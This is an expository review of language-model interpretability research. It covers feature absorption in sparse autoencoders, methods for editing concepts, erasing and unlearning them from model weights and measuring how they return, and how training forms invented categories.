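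### How a sparse autoencoder learns

A sparse autoencoder has an encoder, which turns a model's activation x into a much longer list of numbers f, and a decoder, which uses that list to rebuild x:

f = ReLU(W_e x + b_e)

x̂ = W_d f + b_d

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Each number in f is the activation of one unit of the autoencoder. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) calls these units latents, to distinguish them from the model features they are supposed to capture. Each latent has its own direction, a column of W_d. The reconstruction x̂ is the sum of these directions, each weighted by its latent's activation, plus a constant offset.

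Training minimises

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, weighted by λ, which grows with the total activation of the latents. TopK, another common design, replaces this penalty with a rule that keeps only the K most active latents. In *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders with 65,536 latents on one layer of Gemma-2-2B, using 500 million tokens of text. In one version, an average of 40 latents were active per token.

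Researchers use sparsity as a proxy for meaning because a sparse autoencoder's training loss has no term for concepts. They assume that the sparsest description of an activation will use the same features as the model. This assumption can fail when one feature implies another, as "dog" implies "mammal".

### Splitting and absorption

In a larger dictionary, several narrow latents often replace a general one, which researchers call feature splitting. For example, a latent for mathematics may split into separate latents for algebra and geometry. In one autoencoder for Gemma-2-2B, Chanin and colleagues found a latent for tokens that start with a lower-case "l" and another for those that start with a capital "L". Splitting does little harm if the researcher finds all the narrow latents, but it means a larger dictionary doesn't necessarily contain many more concepts. Bussmann and colleagues cite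 an earlier finding that when a dictionary was doubled in size, only a third of the latents in the larger one represented anything new.

Feature absorption is harder to notice. A general latent seems to represent a whole category but doesn't activate on certain members, because a narrower latent activates on them instead. Chanin and colleagues studied this with the first letters of words, which have clear right answers. They trained a linear probe for each letter on Gemma-2-2B's activations and looked for the latent that best matched each probe.

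In an autoencoder with about 16,000 latents, latent 6510 seemed to represent "starts with S". Its F1 score, which combines how often its activations are correct with the share of S-words it activates on, was 0.81. But it did not activate on "short", even though the probe classified that word correctly and the model could spell it. Latent 1085, which responds to variants of "short", activated instead.

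The direction of latent 1085 had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the "starts with S" probe, about a fifth of latent 6510's. But latent 1085 activated about five times as strongly as latent 6510, so it added a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction. Switching off latent 1085 affected the model's answer about the first letter far more than switching off any other latent. After the researchers removed the probe's direction from latent 1085, switching it off no longer had a significant effect.

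"A is for Absorption" reports absorption in every autoencoder tested, including hundreds of publicly available ones, and more of it in those with larger dictionaries or fewer active latents. The count is probably too low because it includes only cases in which the general latent is completely inactive and a single other latent clearly dominates.

### Why the penalty favours absorption

Let p be the direction for "starts with S" and s the direction for whatever else is specific to the word "short". Both have length 1 and they are at right angles. The activation for "short" is then p + s, and for any other S-word it is p, if we ignore everything else about the word. An autoencoder with two latents can reconstruct both activations perfectly in two ways:

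- **Separate latents.** The first latent has direction p and the second has direction s. Both activate on "short", each with a strength of 1, so the penalty for that word is 2λ.
- **Absorption.** The first latent has direction p but doesn't activate on "short". The second has direction p + s and activates alone, with a strength of 1, so the penalty is λ.

In an artificial example from Chanin and colleagues, the general feature occurs in 25 per cent of activations and the specific one in 5 per cent, always together with the general one. The average penalty is 0.30λ with separate latents (0.20 + 2 × 0.05) and 0.25λ with absorption (0.20 + 0.05). Reconstruction error is zero in both cases, so training favours absorption.

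This slightly overstates the saving, because the vector p + s is longer than the other two. *C²R* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares directions of equal length. The second latent then has to activate with a strength of √2, and the average penalty is 0.27λ, still below 0.30λ. TopK has the same bias, because absorption needs only one active latent, while the separate solution needs two.

The argument depends on the specific feature s implying the general feature p, because a latent with direction p + s would reconstruct s wrongly if s occurred without p. But the implication doesn't have to be perfect. When Chanin and colleagues let s occur alone 5 per cent of the time, the general latent still activated at 0.67 instead of 1 when both features were present.

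*HiPACE* (2026) uses "absorption" for nearly the opposite problem, in which one latent for fruit replaces separate latents for apples, bananas and pears. Suppose k kinds of fruit are active at once, and each has a distinguishing part of size α. Leaving out those parts adds α²k to the reconstruction error, while using one latent instead of k lowers the sparsity penalty by λ(k − 1). The single latent therefore gives a lower total loss when λ is above α²k/(k − 1), the threshold the paper derives. An experimenter with such an autoencoder could change "fruit" but not "apple".

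### Whether the model has the same gaps

Absorption can come entirely from the autoencoder. Chanin and colleagues trained an autoencoder on artificial activations that were sums of four known features, with no language model involved. It recovered all four features when they occurred independently, but absorption appeared when one feature implied another. In Gemma, the same "starts with S" direction is present for "short" and affects the model's answer, which also suggests that the autoencoder causes the absorption. Bussmann and colleagues likewise attribute these problems to the autoencoder's training objective.

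First letters are an easy case, though, because a word either starts with S or it doesn't. Membership in a category can be less clear-cut in a model. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models extended a property of birds more readily to members of the category that resemble birds. If a "bird" latent doesn't activate on "penguin", the cause could be absorption, or the model could represent penguins as less bird-like. To find out, an experimenter could train a "bird" probe on other birds and check whether it classifies penguins as birds. They could then remove the probe's direction from the penguin latent and see whether switching that latent off still affects the model's answers about what penguins are.

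Researchers could easily mistake absorption for separate storage. Suppose a latent specific to Victoria University Press had absorbed the "publisher" direction. Switching off the general "publisher" latent would then change the model's answers about other presses but not about this one. The model would seem to store the fact that this press is a publisher separately, even though it used the same direction for all of them.

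### Autoencoders with several levels

A Matryoshka autoencoder reconstructs each activation several times. Bussmann and colleagues used the first 2,048 latents for the first reconstruction, the first 6,144 for the second, and so on up to all 65,536, and added up the errors. A small dictionary can include few latents as specific as "short", so it has to use the general latent for that word. In the example above, leaving the general latent inactive would raise the squared error of the first reconstruction from 1 to 2.

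With an average of 40 active latents per token, the Matryoshka autoencoder had an absorption rate of 0.05, compared with 0.49 for BatchTopK, a version of TopK that applies its limit across a batch of tokens. It needed one latent per letter on average instead of three. It explained slightly less of the variation in the activations (70 per cent against 72), and training took about 50 per cent longer. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) notes that the method doesn't guarantee the same features from one training run to the next. A "publisher" latent that appeared in only some runs would be weak evidence about the model.

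A matching-pursuit autoencoder selects latents one at a time. It finds the latent whose direction best matches the activation, subtracts that latent's contribution, and repeats the search on the remainder. Costa and colleagues tested it on an artificial hierarchy of 20 concepts. Standard autoencoders mixed up parent and child concepts, while the Matryoshka version kept the levels apart but distorted the relations between siblings. Matching pursuit recovered both the levels and the sibling relations, provided the siblings were not too similar.

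This success did not carry over to a language model. In *Tree SAE*, Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026) tested several designs on GPT-2 small. Matching pursuit gave the best reconstructions, but it did significantly worse than plain TopK on absorption and splitting. Costa and colleagues had worked mainly with models that process images, and they did not claim their method was a better autoencoder in general.

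Other designs build the hierarchy into the autoencoder. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) combines a small dictionary of general concepts with specialised dictionaries for their refinements, following the geometry that Park and colleagues described. In Cao and colleagues' version, each narrow latent has a parent and can activate only when the parent does. This version roughly matched Matryoshka on absorption and splitting and had better reconstructions.

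Cao and colleagues also show that researchers can easily find a hierarchy that isn't there. Earlier work treated one latent as the child of another if the first almost never activated without the second. By this rule, a latent for "Republican" and "Democrat" was a child of a latent for time words such as "today" and "morning", because the time latent happened to activate weakly on the political words. Cao and colleagues therefore also require both latents to align with a probe for the narrower concept. Even then, the hierarchy is partly a product of the autoencoder's design, so it doesn't show that the language model itself looks up a parent category.

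Jin and colleagues change the penalty instead. Their additional term treats each latent's activations across a batch of tokens as one vector and adds up the lengths of these vectors. It applies to pairs of latents with similar directions. Take five S-words, one of which is "short":

| | Separate latents | Absorption |
|---|---|---|
| Usual penalty (sum of activations) | 5 + 1 = 6 | 4 + √2 = 5.41 |
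| New term (sum of lengths) | √5 + 1 = 3.24 | √4 + √2 = 3.41 |

Absorption lowers the usual sparsity penalty but raises the new term. In tests on Gemma-2-2B, adding the term reduced absorption and splitting without making the reconstructions worse. Matryoshka autoencoders still had less of both, but their reconstructions were less accurate. The mathematical guarantee depends on a condition that held for 88 per cent of the absorbed pairs checked.

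These absorption scores all come from the first-letter test. They show that better training can remove many of the gaps, but they don't measure how often a latent for "mammal" or "publisher" has such gaps.

### Four ways to edit a concept

In *Towards a Unified Paradigm of Concept Editing in Large Language Models*, Han, Wu and colleagues (2025) compared sparse autoencoders with three other ways to change a concept. Their concepts were six emotions: happiness, sadness, anger, fear, surprise and disgust. They used Llama 3 8B and Gemma-2-2B, and applied each method to one layer at a time:

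- **Neuron editing** finds MLP neurons that make the emotion word more likely, using the method of Dai and colleagues, and multiplies their activations.
- **Fine-tuning** trains the second matrix of the MLP on examples of the emotion.
- **The sparse autoencoder** sets the latent for the emotion to a fixed, high value.
- **A steering vector** is the average difference between activations for positive and negative examples of the emotion. The researchers add a multiple of it to the activations.

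The models continued prompts such as "Your morning starts with your favorite breakfast. You feel", and GPT-4 rated the strength of the emotion with and without the edit. An edit counted as successful if the rating went up. The researchers checked a sample by hand and agreed with GPT-4 about 92 per cent of the time. The table gives average success rates in per cent.

| Model and layer | Neuron editing | Fine-tuning | Sparse autoencoder | Steering vector |
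|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, layer 5 | 38 | 39 | no latents found | 100 |
| Llama 3 8B, layer 20 | 34 | 26 | 98 | 83 |
| Llama 3 8B, layer 30 | 47 | 36 | 73 | 62 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 5 | 46 | 34 | no average given | 100 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 15 | 45 | 26 | no average given | 99 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 24 | 48 | 27 | 96 | 47 |

Han and colleagues' conclusion that the sparse autoencoder is the most reliable method holds only in the three layers where they found latents for all six emotions. In the two earlier Gemma layers, they found a latent for sadness but none for the other five emotions. An experimenter who can choose the layer would do at least as well with a steering vector, which had the highest score for each model.

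Neuron editing and fine-tuning may have had little effect. If an edit changed the text without making it more emotional, the rating would still go up almost half the time, ignoring ties. The researchers acknowledge that the fine-tuning results may also reflect the simple training data more than the method.

They then tested whether strengthening "anger" also made related words more likely. This table shows how many times more likely each group of words became, calculated from their published probabilities:

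| Words | Neuron editing | Sparse autoencoder | Steering vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Anger" | 7 | 1,107 | 9 |
| Synonyms, such as "rage" | 1.8 | 220 | 9 |
| Related words, such as "argument" | 1.0 | 54 | 20 |

Han and colleagues infer that neuron editing finds a pattern in the text, whereas the sparse autoencoder finds the concept. But the autoencoder edit also raised the probability of "anger" about 150 times as much as neuron editing did. The steering vector is a fairer comparison because it raised that probability only slightly more than neuron editing did, yet it had a much larger effect on synonyms and related words. This supports their view of neuron editing, although the test covers only one emotion and one prompt.

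The edits probably did little general damage. On four of five standard benchmarks, Llama's average fell by 0.6 to 2.6 points across the four methods. On the fifth, HellaSwag, every edited version scored 15 to 19 points higher than the unedited model, which looks more like a problem with the baseline than an improvement. HellaSwag alone accounts for the rise in the five-benchmark average under all four methods.

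"Editing a concept" here means steering a model's outputs, whereas Wang and colleagues gave categories new definitions. Han and colleagues state that they want to guide a model's outputs "rather than updating knowledge". *Why Steering Works*, by Xu, Wu and colleagues, likewise measures how strongly an intervention makes a model favour a concept and whether the model's text remains coherent and useful. Strengthening an "anger" latent makes a model write angrier text, but that is no reason to expect the model to define anger differently or to change which feelings it counts as anger.

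A sparse autoencoder could still help test a redefinition. After a weight edit that restricts "publisher" to companies that print musical scores, the "publisher" latent should activate less on Victoria University Press and about as strongly as before on Boosey & Hawkes. The experimenter would have to check for absorption before the edit. If a narrower latent for book presses already activated instead of the general one, the "publisher" latent would be inactive on Victoria University Press whether or not the edit worked.

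## Removing a concept from the weights

Researchers also use sparse autoencoders to remove concepts from a model's weights. Developers mainly want to remove dangerous, private or copyrighted material, but removing a concept could also help show whether a model's knowledge of which things belong to a category, and of the category's general properties, depends on one stored concept.

Erasure studies rarely test whether a concept can be changed separately from the facts about its instances, because the "concept" they remove is usually a topic with all its facts. *Concept Unlearning in Large Language Models via Self-Constructed Knowledge Triplets* (2025) defines a concept as an entity, such as a person or an event, together with the facts that link directly to it. *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models* (Gur-Arieh, Suslik and colleagues, 2025) uses a looser definition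 that covers Harry Potter, Sundays and guns.

Erasing Harry Potter from a model should remove facts about his friends, his school and his author along with him. Success shows that a method can remove a set of related facts, but not that it can remove a category while keeping the facts about its members. Even when the target is a real category, such as guns, the scoring is unsuited to this question, because a correct answer about a particular rifle would presumably count as a failure of the erasure.

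The nearest test of a category comes from models that generate images. In *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, Saha, Saha and colleagues (2025) applied six erasure methods to Stable Diffusion. After they erased "vehicle", the model could still draw a car when asked. Across six categories, subclasses survived the erasure in more than 80 per cent of cases. The model may store the category separately from its members, but there is another possible explanation. At least three of the methods edit the parts of the model through which a prompt's words influence the image, and a prompt for a car doesn't contain the word "vehicle", so the edit may not have affected it. *Lifting Data-Tracing Machine Unlearning to Knowledge-Tracing for Foundation Models* (2025) suggests the reverse test, in which a model forgets retrievers but retains dogs.

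Some of a concept's properties should remain in the model after the concept is removed. *UnUnlearning* (2024) argues that even a perfect removal of "tiger" would leave stripes and tails, because they are also part of the model's concept of a zebra. Removing them too would damage that concept.

### Erasing features from the MLPs

Gur-Arieh and colleagues' method, PISCES, edits W₂, the matrix that produces an MLP's output. Each neuron has its own vector in this matrix, and the output is the sum of these vectors, each multiplied by its neuron's activation. One vector can carry parts of several concepts, so deleting it would also remove unrelated knowledge. PISCES tries to take out only the part that concerns the target:

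1. **Find the features.** For every feature of a sparse autoencoder trained on MLP outputs, calculate which tokens its direction makes more or less likely. Keep the features whose strongest tokens mostly concern the target, and check them by hand.
2. **Find the vectors.** Pass every MLP vector through the autoencoder to measure how much of each feature it contains. If m is a vector's score for a feature and M is the highest score of any vector, select the vector when m ≥ τM. The threshold τ lies between 0 and 1.
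3. **Edit the vectors.** Change m to −μM, convert the result back into an MLP vector, and put it in place of the old one.

The method leaves the other vectors alone because each conversion introduces a small error, and thousands of small errors could damage the model.

Step 3 removes the feature when μ is 0 and reverses it when μ is larger. For example, if M is 10, m is 6 and μ is 2, the vector's score goes from 6 to −20. A vector that used to make words about Harry Potter more likely then makes them less likely. Some of PISCES's effect could therefore come from actively suppressing the concept rather than removing it.

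The researchers tested eleven targets, including Harry Potter, baseball and uranium. They compared PISCES with MEMIT and AlphaEdit, which edit individual facts, and with RMU and ELM, which train the model to forget. RMU pushes the model's activations on text about the target in random directions, and ELM trains a small add-on to the weights. For each target, they asked the model 50 open-ended questions about it and others about related topics, such as *The Lord of the Rings* for Harry Potter. They measured general ability with MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam.

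They also retrained each edited model on text about the target, after removing any passages that answered the test questions. If the model could then answer those questions, the edit had probably left the answers in its weights. All figures in the table are percentages of the unedited model's score.

| Model | Method | Target | Related topics | MMLU | Target after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
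| Gemma-2-2B | MEMIT | 16.1 | 38.0 | 56.9 | 52.1 |
| | AlphaEdit | 24.5 | 40.1 | 57.0 | 79.5 |
| | ELM | 15.0 | 53.9 | 89.3 | 85.4 |
| | RMU | 21.8 | 77.2 | 92.3 | 79.4 |
| | PISCES | 14.3 | 84.1 | 97.2 | 51.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | MEMIT | 24.5 | 58.7 | 92.8 | 100.8 |
| | AlphaEdit | 73.6 | 77.2 | 80.7 | 102.3 |
| | ELM | 21.2 | 71.1 | 98.2 | 103.1 |
| | RMU | 8.3 | 86.7 | 99.3 | 93.2 |
| | PISCES | 7.7 | 87.6 | 99.4 | 65.4 |

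On Llama, PISCES and RMU are too close to separate on the first three measures. They differ clearly in the last column, where RMU's erasure almost disappeared after retraining and PISCES kept about a third of its effect. On Gemma, MEMIT's erasure looks as durable as PISCES's, but MEMIT had damaged the model so much overall that retraining started from a much weaker model.

PISCES worked best when the autoencoder had features that closely matched the target, as it did for golf and baseball, and worst for uranium. Across the eleven targets, closer matches went with lower accuracy after erasure (a correlation of −0.72). A feature for sports in general didn't count as a match for baseball. A failed erasure may therefore reflect a gap in the autoencoder's dictionary and be weak evidence of how the model stores the target.

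### Editing the token embeddings

PISCES doesn't change the token embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens before the first layer. Suslik, Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Don't Forget Your Embeddings*, suspected that erased knowledge returns partly because of this gap. Their method, EMBER, takes the tokens from 300 sentences about the target and 300 ordinary sentences, and approximates each token's embedding as a sum of shared directions:

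e_t ≈ Σᵢ Y_{i,t} zᵢ

Here zᵢ is a direction and Y_{i,t} is the amount of it in token t. Each direction may appear in only 1 per cent of the tokens, which encourages the method to find directions that a few related words share, such as "Hogwarts" and "wand". EMBER keeps the directions that are much stronger in tokens found only in the target sentences than in tokens found only in the ordinary ones. A language model then checks whether the tokens fit the target. Finally, EMBER subtracts those directions:

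e_t ← e_t − δ Σ Y_{i,t} zᵢ, summed over the target's directions

With δ = 1, this removes exactly the estimated contribution of the target. Larger values remove more than was there, and often worked better.

The researchers tested 18 targets with four-option questions, on which guessing would score 25 per cent. They combined EMBER with RMU and with CRISP, which fine-tunes a model to suppress autoencoder features linked to the target. They also tried two cruder edits to the same tokens. One replaced each embedding with the average over the whole vocabulary, and the other added random noise.

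| Accuracy on the target (%) | Gemma-2-2B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 73.3 | 84.4 |
| Average embedding | 62.8 | 69.6 |
| Random noise | 62.2 | 76.9 |
| EMBER alone | 49.4 | 45.8 |
| RMU | 43.4 | 22.8 |
| RMU with EMBER | 29.9 | 22.2 |
| CRISP | 32.9 | 36.9 |
| CRISP with EMBER | 29.2 | 26.9 |

EMBER made a larger difference after retraining. With RMU alone, Llama had fallen to the level of guessing, but retraining brought it back to 70 per cent. With EMBER added, retraining brought it back to only 47 per cent. Adding EMBER to CRISP lowered the figure after retraining from 76 to 52 per cent.

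The edits were fairly selective. They changed at most 0.14 per cent of the vocabulary for any target, and EMBER alone only slightly worsened answers about related topics. After the researchers erased Harry Potter from Gemma with EMBER and an MLP edit, the model could still describe Prince Harry but couldn't name the main character of *Harry Potter*. The damage was greater for words closely tied to the target. After the researchers erased Valentine's Day from Llama in the same way, the model got stuck in a repetitive loop when asked for a romantic film.

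Suslik and colleagues conclude that embeddings contain part of the model's knowledge of a concept. Their results also fit a simpler account, in which embeddings identify the topic and later layers supply the facts. An edit that stops the model from recognising "Hogwarts" would also stop it from recalling those facts, wherever they are stored. Yona and colleagues' entity neurons work in much the same way.

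The average-embedding test favours the simpler account. Replacing a token's embedding with the vocabulary's average removes everything specific to that token, including any information about the target, yet it left accuracy 13 points higher than EMBER did on Gemma and 24 points higher on Llama. EMBER must therefore do more than delete information from those embeddings. It may subtract too much and give later layers a misleading vector, which could be harder to correct from the surrounding words than the average one.

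### Knowledge that remains after erasure

The question format affects how complete an erasure looks. After RMU, Gemma correctly answered only 7 per cent of open questions about the targets, but 43 per cent of multiple-choice questions. Suslik and colleagues left PISCES out of their main comparison because it suppresses open-ended answers and does poorly on multiple-choice questions. Gur-Arieh and colleagues measured its effect on the target only with open questions, so their figures probably overstate how much it removed.

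Hong, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Intrinsic Evaluation of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces*, looked in the weights themselves for knowledge that remains after unlearning. They searched two models for single MLP vectors that promote words about one concept. One such vector in LLaMA-2-7B-chat promotes "Harry", "Hog", "wand" and "magic". They kept a vector only if adding noise to it changed the model's answers about its concept but had little effect on answers about five other concepts. The 285 vectors they kept make up the ConceptVectors benchmark. The benchmark leaves out concepts for which they found no such vector, so it can't show how often a model concentrates a concept in a single vector.

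The researchers then used several kinds of fine-tuning to make the models forget each concept. This changed the models' answers greatly but barely changed the vectors, whose cosine similarity before and after was 0.999. Adversarial prompts usually made the vectors more active again and could bring back the information. Hong and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning suppresses knowledge without erasing it, much as Holmov and colleagues concluded when a mask reversed ROME edits. Hong's team acknowledges that fine-tuning may still have removed related knowledge from attention or from other parts of the MLPs.

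Damaging the vector directly had a strong but not very selective effect. The researchers added noise to the vector, then trained only that vector to make text about the concept less likely. They compared the wording of the new and old answers using BLEU, where a score of 1 means identical.

| | LLaMA-2-7B-chat | OLMo-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about the erased concept | 0.46 | 0.31 |
| Questions about other concepts | 0.53 | 0.45 |

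In LLaMA, answers about other concepts changed almost as much as answers about the target. BLEU measures wording, so many of the changed answers may still have been correct. But the researchers had chosen these vectors because they seemed to contribute to only one concept. Either the vectors also contribute to other concepts, or the extra training made their output disruptive in general.

Nobody knows exactly which weights store a given fact in an ordinary model. Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026), in *LACUNA*, avoided this problem by choosing the weights in advance. They trained models on the details of invented people, such as their email addresses. They divided these people into groups and assigned each group a randomly chosen 5 per cent of the eligible weights, which were the only weights that training on that group's details could change. They then measured how accurately an unlearning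 method targeted the right weights, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

For email addresses in the one-billion-parameter model, none of the three existing methods scored much above chance. The best, SimNPO, scored 0.515, compared with 0.915 for a method that was given the addresses' location. SimNPO still suppressed the addresses almost as well. After retraining on other people's details, the model leaked fewer addresses if they had been removed with the location-informed method. Hase and colleagues had found that the location of a fact hardly predicts where an edit will work. These results suggest that location matters more for whether a removal lasts than for whether it works at first. For phone numbers and driver's licences, however, SimNPO held up as well as the location-informed method.

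### Relearning removed concepts

In *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024) removed the concept of place names, which is closer to a category. They trained three small models to label names in a text as places, people or organisations. They then ranked the neurons by how distinctively each responded to place names, switched off the top half, and trained the models on the task again.

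Pruning DistilBERT lowered its F1 score for all kinds of names from 0.94 to 0.03, but two passes through the training data brought it back to 0.92. Before the pruning, the last layer had the largest share of neurons that responded strongly to places, and afterwards an earlier layer did. Some neurons that took over had already responded to similar words. One that used to respond to "Bronze" and "Egyptian" began to respond to "Maltese" and "Malaysian" as well. Lo and colleagues warn that the link between a neuron's old and new roles is uncertain.

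The new training data contained labelled place names, so the model could have relearned the category from scratch. The removal also affected much more than place names, because DistilBERT became about as bad at labelling names in general as at labelling places. In DistilGPT2, switching off random neurons lowered the score more (from 0.44 to 0.22) than switching off those linked to places (from 0.43 to 0.39). The ranking evidently didn't pick out the neurons that mattered most for the task.

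A stricter test retrains a model without showing it the removed concept. Kodama, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability*, did this with two-layer networks small enough for researchers to read what the weights encode. Each network learned a formula such as

(x₁ and x₂ and x₃ and x₄) or (x₅ and x₆ and x₇ and x₈)

The network should answer yes if every variable in at least one bracket is true. Each bracket, or clause, stands for a concept, and the first layer's weights show which neurons detect it. The researchers removed a clause in three ways:

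- **Gradient ascent** trains the network to get the clause wrong.
- **Task-vector subtraction** trains a copy to detect the clause better, then moves the original weights in the opposite direction.
- **Distillation** trains a new network to imitate the old one, using data without the clause.

They then trained each network for up to 60 epochs on only the other clauses. The table shows how often a network again detected at least 80 per cent of the examples of the removed clause.

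| Method | Clauses with separate variables | Clauses that share variables |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 46% | 83% |
| Task-vector subtraction | 83% | 100% |
| Distillation | 0% | 6% |

Gradient ascent and task-vector subtraction left the encoding of the clauses almost unchanged, but the distilled network had an entirely different encoding. The distilled networks also failed to recover the clause within 60 epochs when trained on all the original data, including the clause. This suggests that the quick recoveries depended on what remained in the old weights.

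After task-vector subtraction, nearly all the movement during recovery was along the line between the erased weights and the original ones (91 to 100 per cent on average). For clauses with four variables, a change in a random direction would average about 42 per cent. The measure ignores which way along the line the weights moved, but the clause returned, which suggests that they moved back towards the original weights. Random drift is therefore unlikely to explain the recovery. It is not yet known whether language models behave the same way, since their concepts are far less tidy than these clauses.

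### Overlap and its rivals

If concepts overlap in storage, removing one should damage related topics. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that all the methods harmed related topics more than they harmed MMLU scores. But the two scales are not equivalent. Unedited Gemma scores about 54 per cent on MMLU, and a model that guessed every answer would keep almost half of that score, while guessing on open questions would earn almost nothing.

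The damage to related knowledge also depends heavily on the method. MEMIT left Gemma with 38 per cent of its original score on related topics and PISCES with 84 per cent, although both started with the same stored knowledge. Much of the damage must therefore come from imprecise edits. Many unlearning methods also train on general text to protect other knowledge, but that text may not cover the topics closest to the target.

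Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, provide the best evidence that overlap itself makes a difference. They trained six language models on the same Wikipedia text. In five of them, biology articles could change only a small dedicated set of weights for part of the training, and the length of that part varied between models. This made the models' activations for biology more distinct from those for other topics. They then used the same three methods to make each model forget biology.

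When the models forgot equal amounts, the most disentangled ones suffered about a quarter as much damage to other topics as the ordinary model did under two of the three unlearning methods. Under the third, they suffered about three quarters as much, and the margins of error overlapped. The special training may have changed other things about the models, and the researchers measured entanglement in activations, not in shared weights. However, the data and unlearning methods can't explain the difference, because they were the same for all the models.

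Overlap might also determine which facts an erasure damages most. Shah, Hu and Le (2025), in *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers*, scored questions about Harry Potter and US senators by how closely the names in them were connected in books or articles. Before unlearning, models answered questions with well-connected names more accurately. This relationship weakened after a method that trained the models to give generic continuations, and reversed after gradient ascent, with correlations between −0.14 and −0.25. Shah and colleagues suggest that well-connected facts share weights with many others, so training the model to forget one damages the rest. The reversal could also occur because well-connected names appear more often in the text the models were trained to forget.

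Relearning is weaker evidence of overlap, because an erased fact can return even if it shares no weights with other facts. The erasure may have only suppressed it, another route to it may have survived, or the new text may have let the model infer it. Recovery from unrelated data is more informative. In Kodama and colleagues' networks, it was more common when clauses shared variables, but it also occurred when they shared none, so shared variables can't fully explain it. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025) reports that retraining a language model on the erased material restores it fastest, and that related or unrelated text restores it more slowly.

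This evidence of overlap doesn't show whether the model stores a category as a single thing. To test that, an experimenter could erase "publisher" using text that names no publishers, then ask the model about Victoria University Press. If publishers share one stored category, the model should lose the properties it had inferred from that category, such as signing contracts with authors, but still place the press in Wellington.

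## How training builds and revises categories

Weight edits and erasures start from a finished model, so they provide little evidence about how a category got into the weights. To watch a category form, researchers need one that is new to the model. *Latent Taxonomies*, a 2026 paper by Jan Sobotka and colleagues, reports an experiment of this kind.

### Learning a category that no text names

The researchers invented eight entities and arranged them in a tree. All eight shared two properties, the entities in each half of the tree shared two more, and each pair within a half shared another two. Two entities therefore had six properties in common if they formed a pair, four if they were in different pairs in the same half, and two if they were in different halves. The names and properties were pronounceable nonsense, as in "bisder gruffles deakly". The text never named or defined a category,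 so a category existed only through the properties its members shared. The researchers point out that a label such as "is an animal" would just have been one more shared property.

They then resumed the training of Pythia and OLMo 2, two families of open models, at sizes from 70 million to 7 billion parameters. For 5,000 steps, four of the 32 sequences in each batch stated the invented facts, and the other 28 came from the models' usual training text.

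One entity also had an extra property, P, which the text never mentioned for its partner. Each of the six entities outside that pair had an extra property of its own, C₁ to C₆. The test was whether the model would extend P to the partner more readily than it extended the other six:

induction advantage = average over prompts of [log p(P | partner) − mean of log p(Cᵢ | partner)]

If a model assigned a probability of 0.06 to P and 0.02 to each of the other properties after the partner's name, the advantage would be log 3, or about 1.1. An advantage of zero would mean that the model did not use the categories.

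In Pythia 160M and OLMo 2 1B, the probability of P for the partner rose well above that of the other properties, but stayed below the probability of P for the entity that had P in training. The difference disappeared when Sobotka and colleagues left out the shared properties. Ten of the twelve test prompts used wordings absent from training, so the models had not just learned to complete a particular sentence.

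If the models had stored every property entirely separately, P would have stayed with one entity. But P could spread without a stored entry for the category if the two partners had similar activations. The activations did become similar. The researchers paired the entities whose activations were closest, then paired the pairs. After the training, this reproduced the whole tree in OLMo 2 1B and nearly did in Pythia 160M, whereas before the training it failed in both models. The procedure always gives a tree of the right shape, but eight entities can be placed in that tree in 315 ways, so a perfect match is unlikely to be luck, even though each published tree comes from a single run.

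The experiment can't separate category membership from similarity because, by design, the entities in a category are those with the most in common. Rodriguez and colleagues tried to separate the two for birds and robins.

### Larger models and fading categories

The induction advantage was smaller in larger models. Among the Pythia models it was greatest at 70 million parameters, and in OLMo 2 it was greater at 1 billion than at 7 billion. Sobotka and colleagues suggest that a large model memorises each fact so quickly that it has little need to represent what the entities share. The larger Pythia models did memorise the facts faster. If the explanation is right, the same text could lead a small model to use shared storage and a large one to store the facts separately.

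This may not carry over to the categories that large models learn in practice. Every model size was trained on the same amount of invented text, and a large model might form the categories after seeing more of it. Each size also kept the learning rate from its original training run, so size was not the only difference. The advantage was smaller in models with more parameters, but it was generally larger when training started from later checkpoints of the same model, which had already had more ordinary training.

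Within a few hundred steps after the invented text stopped, the models had lost both the individual facts and the tendency to extend properties. A category such as "bird" is less likely to be lost, because ordinary text keeps mentioning birds.

Some evidence suggests that training keeps acting on real categories long after a model has learned them. In *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026) followed 12 linguistic properties, including the broad kind of thing a noun refers to, through the training of Pythia-410M and Pythia-1B. At each of 19 checkpoints, they trained a probe for each property and measured how much of the training loss's gradient lay along the probe's directions, compared with random directions. They subtracted the same measurement for a probe trained on random labels.

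For most of the categories in Pythia-1B, this pressure peaked between steps 64 and 1,000 of 143,000. In 9 of the 12 cases (11 in the smaller model), the first clear peak came before the steepest rise in the probe's performance. The pressure on noun types then fell but stayed above zero. That would fit a category that needs regular reinforcement, but a gradient along those directions could also mean the model is using the category to predict words.

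### Replacing one grouping with another

Sobotka and colleagues also tested what happens when a model has to regroup things it has already learned about. After training the model on one tree, they trained it on another that had the same eight names in different groups. Names that had been grouped together were now in separate categories, and the new groups had new shared properties.

The model gradually stopped extending properties within the old groups. It began extending them within the new groups, but less strongly than a model that had the same amount of training on the second tree and none on the first. The researchers conclude that traces of the old grouping remained and interfered with the new one.

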